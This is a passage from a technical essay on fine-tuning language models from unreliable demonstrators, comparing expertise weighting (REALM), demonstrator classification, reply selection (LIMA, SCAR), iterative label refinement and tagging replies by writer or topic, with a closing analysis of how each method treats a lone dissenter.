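In simulations with three annotators whose expertise values were 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the largest model averaged 64% on five sets of questions when trained with REALM, compared with 47% with ordinary SFT and 71% when trained on correct labels. The two weak annotators were right only 10% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On questions with two options, ordinary SFT learned to give their wrong answers and scored 26%, while REALM scored 76%.

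The formula alone can't explain that success, because a model that reversed every answer and treated the two weak annotators as the experts would fit the labels better, with an average loss of 0.45 instead of 0.57. REALM probably avoided this because Flan-T5 already favoured many of the right answers before training, which raised the good annotator's expertise value above the others early on. This would also explain why the expertise values had to change quickly. When they changed slowly, the 250-million-parameter model's accuracy on these questions fell from 66% to 41%.

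REALM doesn't work for open-ended replies, because there is no fixed list of answers for a careless writer to guess from, and a bad essay isn't a random draw from all possible essays.

### Errors that follow a pattern

People's mistakes often have a pattern, but ILEED and REALM both assume that they don't. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that all demonstrators mix the same good policy with the same bad one, in different proportions. Their method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Suppose one demonstrator acts well 90% of the time and another 10%, and both supply equal amounts of data. A good action then comes from the first demonstrator nine times out of ten, so predicting who acted also helps predict whether the action is good.

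Each person's proportion is unknown, so the method alternates between scoring the actions and using the scores to re-estimate the proportions. The learner then practises the task with the scores as its reward, while training continues to correct the scores.

The data would look the same if the good and bad policies were swapped and each proportion changed from $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$. An expert therefore has to check at least one action to establish which policy is good. Pan, Lu and colleagues used five checks in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well.

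They tested the method on simulated walking, running and swimming robots, with six software demonstrators that mixed actions from a fully trained policy and a half-trained one. When the demonstrators acted well between 5% and 15% of the time, the method scored 5,932 on a four-legged walking task, compared with 1,377 for ILEED and 6,766 for the fully trained policy. But the researchers also supplied the share of good data as an input, and when they set it to 20% instead of the true 10%, the score fell to 1,757. Human demonstrators would also go wrong in more than one way, whereas these demonstrators' bad actions all came from the half-trained policy.

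### Choosing consistent replies

Selection avoids the need for a model of people's errors. *LIMA* (2023), an influential early example, fine-tuned a language model on only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and replies. Raters tended to prefer the model's outputs to those of Alpaca 65B, which had 52 times as much training data. However, the small set left gaps, and the model responded safely to only six of ten malicious prompts.

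According to *SCAR*, experts had also made the style of LIMA's replies consistent, so the result doesn't show whether quality or consistency mattered more. *SCAR* tested this by comparing three kinds of reply to similar prompts: replies written by people, human replies rewritten by a chatbot, and replies the chatbot wrote itself. The rewriting kept the content but made the form more uniform. The chatbot's own replies were more predictable in content too.

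With GPT-3.5 as the chatbot, a model judge rated the human, rewritten and direct replies about equally helpful. Yet Llama 3 8B beat a GPT-4 model in 1.9% of comparisons after training on the human replies, 3.6% after training on the rewritten ones and 5.7% after training on the direct ones. Another model judged these comparisons and may have favoured chatbot-like text, but the order was the same for programming, where the test was whether the code ran correctly. First attempts succeeded 26.6% of the time after training on the human replies, 29.8% after the rewritten ones and 31.0% after the direct ones.

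Consistency didn't make up for wrong answers. A weaker chatbot's direct answers to the programming questions were consistent but often wrong, and training on them gave 26.4%, no better than training on the human replies.

The selection method trains a ranking model to score direct replies highest, rewritten ones next and human ones lowest, if they pass a quality check. The developer then keeps the highest-scoring replies. With 5,000 examples chosen this way from a set of 320,000, the win rate of the OLMo 7B model rose from 3.9% to 5.6%. Without the quality check, a ranking model that had learned from the weaker chatbot tended to select consistent but wrong replies. If all the replies in a set come from one chatbot, the method gains only one to three points over simpler methods.

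This ranking affects whose work is kept, although it doesn't use anyone's name. It favours people who write like a chatbot and give the expected answer, even when a less familiar answer is better.

### Repairing demonstrations

Developers can also replace bad replies and keep the prompts. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) split a demonstration set in half and train a model on each half. Each model answers the prompts in the other half, because on its own half it might repeat mistakes it has memorised. An annotator compares each original reply with the new one, and the better reply goes into the next training set. At most 15% of the replies change in each round, after which a fresh model trains on the result.

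The usual alternative is to use the comparisons for preference optimisation. Ye and colleagues compared data repair with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, using small language models to stand in for unreliable people. Repairing the data helped more in all four combinations of task and model than DPO, which brought little or no improvement. With unreliable comparisons, DPO can train the model towards worse answers unless a strong penalty keeps it close to its starting point, but that penalty also preserves the errors it learned from the demonstrations.

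A study with people gave a similar result. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 replies. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another later replaced this with a model's correct explanation.

The comparisons are essential, because the model became worse when the researchers replaced the same share of replies without asking anyone. Ye and colleagues say that the data will improve as long as annotators choose the better reply more than half the time, but this holds only if the new replies are better at least as often as they are worse. Suppose 20 of 100 new replies are better than the originals and 80 are worse, and annotators choose correctly 70% of the time. They will accept 14 better replies and 24 worse ones. Accepting more worse replies than better ones becomes more likely in later rounds, when fewer bad originals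 remain.

### Telling the model who wrote each reply

Labelling keeps all the replies. The developer puts a tag in front of each one, such as "writer 7", "experienced lawyer" or the name of a website. Cross-entropy then pushes the model towards that writer's policy instead of the pooled one:

$$q(y\mid x,\text{writer }i)\approx p_i(y\mid x).$$

The developer or user chooses the tag when the model is in use. Drawing tags at random in proportion to each writer's share of the data would reproduce the pooled policy.

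The ratings supplied to the chess models Maia-2 and Allie are tags of this kind, and so are the ID numbers that helped models predict annotators' judgements. Allie played below the level of its highest rating setting, so a tag doesn't guarantee the skill it specifies. Ghiasvand and colleagues mention jury learning, a related method that lets a developer choose which mix of annotators a prediction should reflect.

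Language models can often infer which individual is writing without a tag, but a tag makes the choice of writer explicit from the first word. A user's spelling then has less influence over whose opinions they get.

Tagging demonstrations by individual requires enough data from each person. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors wrote about 325 demonstrations each on average, which might be enough to learn someone's manner but not their views on most subjects. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote far fewer each. Tagging demonstrations by demographic group instead would usually reveal little about any one person's views.

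Tags can also describe the content of a text, whoever wrote it. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had a language model tag documents with topics, places, people and other features. They trained new models on the tagged documents and then on tagged instructions and replies. In the second stage, the models learned to write a reply that fits its tags, but the loss ignored the tags themselves. The range of subjects therefore came from the broad first stage, and the manner of answering came from the demonstrations:

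$$q(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z).$$

Here $z$ is a set of tags, $R$ gives their probabilities after the first stage, and $Q$ is the way of replying that SFT taught. When someone asks for a story, the model first draws tags, such as "Baghdad", and then writes a story that matches them.

The researchers measured the variety of stories by the average entropy of features such as setting, genre and the main character's name. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, the entropy was 8.56 after general training, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the tags. When the model trained with tags wrote its story without them, the entropy fell to 7.01. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was about the same with and without tags (36.4% and 35.4%).

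Adding tags only at the SFT stage recovered much less variety than adding them in both stages. For a one-billion-parameter model, entropy was 6.64 with ordinary SFT, 7.06 with tags in SFT alone and 7.67 with tags in both stages. Tagging both stages may matter less when the tags name a writer, because a developer can supply the name and the model doesn't have to produce a plausible one.

The method deliberately departs from the demonstrators' proportions. In a test with about 200,000 short stories, Springer and colleagues limited the demonstrations to 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary SFT, the model's output was more varied when the demonstrations covered more topics. The variety of the tagged model's output depended much less on the number of topics. The method lets the developer choose which features should vary, whereas some losses preserve diversity by flattening all of a model's probabilities.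 But it restores the range found in the general training text, which may not include the views of a minority among the demonstrators.

### A lone dissenter

Two new pools each contain ten writers. In the first, nine believe that no court will enforce a loan between siblings, and the tenth knows that this is false. In the second, nine think that siblings should lend each other money, and the tenth thinks that debts have no place in a family. Each writer gives the same answer every time.

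With two possible answers, REALM's formula treats the pools identically. The average loss is 0.07 if the model learns the nine writers' answer and gives the tenth writer an expertise of 0, but 0.62 if it learns the tenth writer's answer. Training on these replies alone therefore favours the majority. The tenth writer's replies then have no effect on the model, whereas ordinary SFT would have given their answer a probability of 10%. The method discards a correct answer in one pool and a minority value in the other, treating both as noise.

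Training can identify a lone expert more easily when the other annotators disagree among themselves. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated one annotator who was right 90% of the time and nine who were right 10% of the time. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options each, the nine spread their errors evenly. REALM estimated the expert's expertise at 0.74 and the others' at 0.004, and reached 53% accuracy, compared with 21% for ordinary SFT. On questions with two options, the nine usually gave the same wrong answer, and REALM's accuracy was 44%, worse than random guessing. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of estimating expertise with only two options, but a shared misconception would produce the same pattern of labels.

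Dawid–Skene was more vulnerable than REALM when most annotators were bad. In a test where one good annotator and two bad ones each labelled every OpenBookQA question, Dawid–Skene scored 19% and REALM scored 57%.

A good record on other questions can let a dissenter who is right about a fact outweigh the majority. Suppose a developer finds, from answers it can check, that the tenth writer has an expertise of 0.9 and the other nine have only 0.1 each. By REALM's formula, the tenth writer's answer to a new two-option question is then about three times as likely to be right as the answer the other nine give. If the nine each have an expertise of 0.3, their answer is about 14 times as likely to be right as the tenth writer's. The calculation assumes that the writers make mistakes independently, which they don't if they all read the same misleading article. A developer also can't tell from a good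 record on legal facts whose values a model should follow.

Selection and repair also tend to remove the dissenter's reply. *SCAR* ranks predictable replies higher, though its quality check could keep a correct dissenting reply if the judge knew the law. In iterative label refinement, the model will usually propose the majority's answer. If an annotator from the same pool compares that answer with the dissenter's, they will choose the majority's nine times out of ten. A dissenting reply that goes through two such comparisons has a 1% chance of surviving.

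The method of Pan, Lu and colleagues can separate the two kinds of answer without automatically favouring the majority, but an expert must say which kind is good. Anyone who looks up the law can do this for the first pool, but for the second, the expert's judgement would only record their own values.

Tags preserve the dissent in both pools. A model can learn that writer 10 disagrees, and a developer can ask for that writer's answer. But the tag doesn't show whether writer 10 is right, and if the developer always chooses another tag, users won't see the dissent.

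To tell the cases apart, a developer has to go back to the writers. The table shows what the developer would expect to find by asking each dissenter again some weeks later, checking their claims, and showing their reasons to the other writers.

| Reason for the dissent | Same answer later? | Does a reliable source support it? | Do the others change their minds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careless slip | Probably not | No | No |
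| A firmly held mistake | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Knowledge that the others lack | Yes | Yes | Often |
| A minority value | Yes | No source can settle it | Rarely |

These checks take too much work to run on every reply, but expertise estimates can show where to start. A consistent writer who gets a low weight is worth questioning before training begins. If the writer is right about the law, the developer should correct the other nine replies. If the disagreement is about values, the developer can keep the reply under its own tag or take the question to whoever writes the policy all the demonstrators follow.
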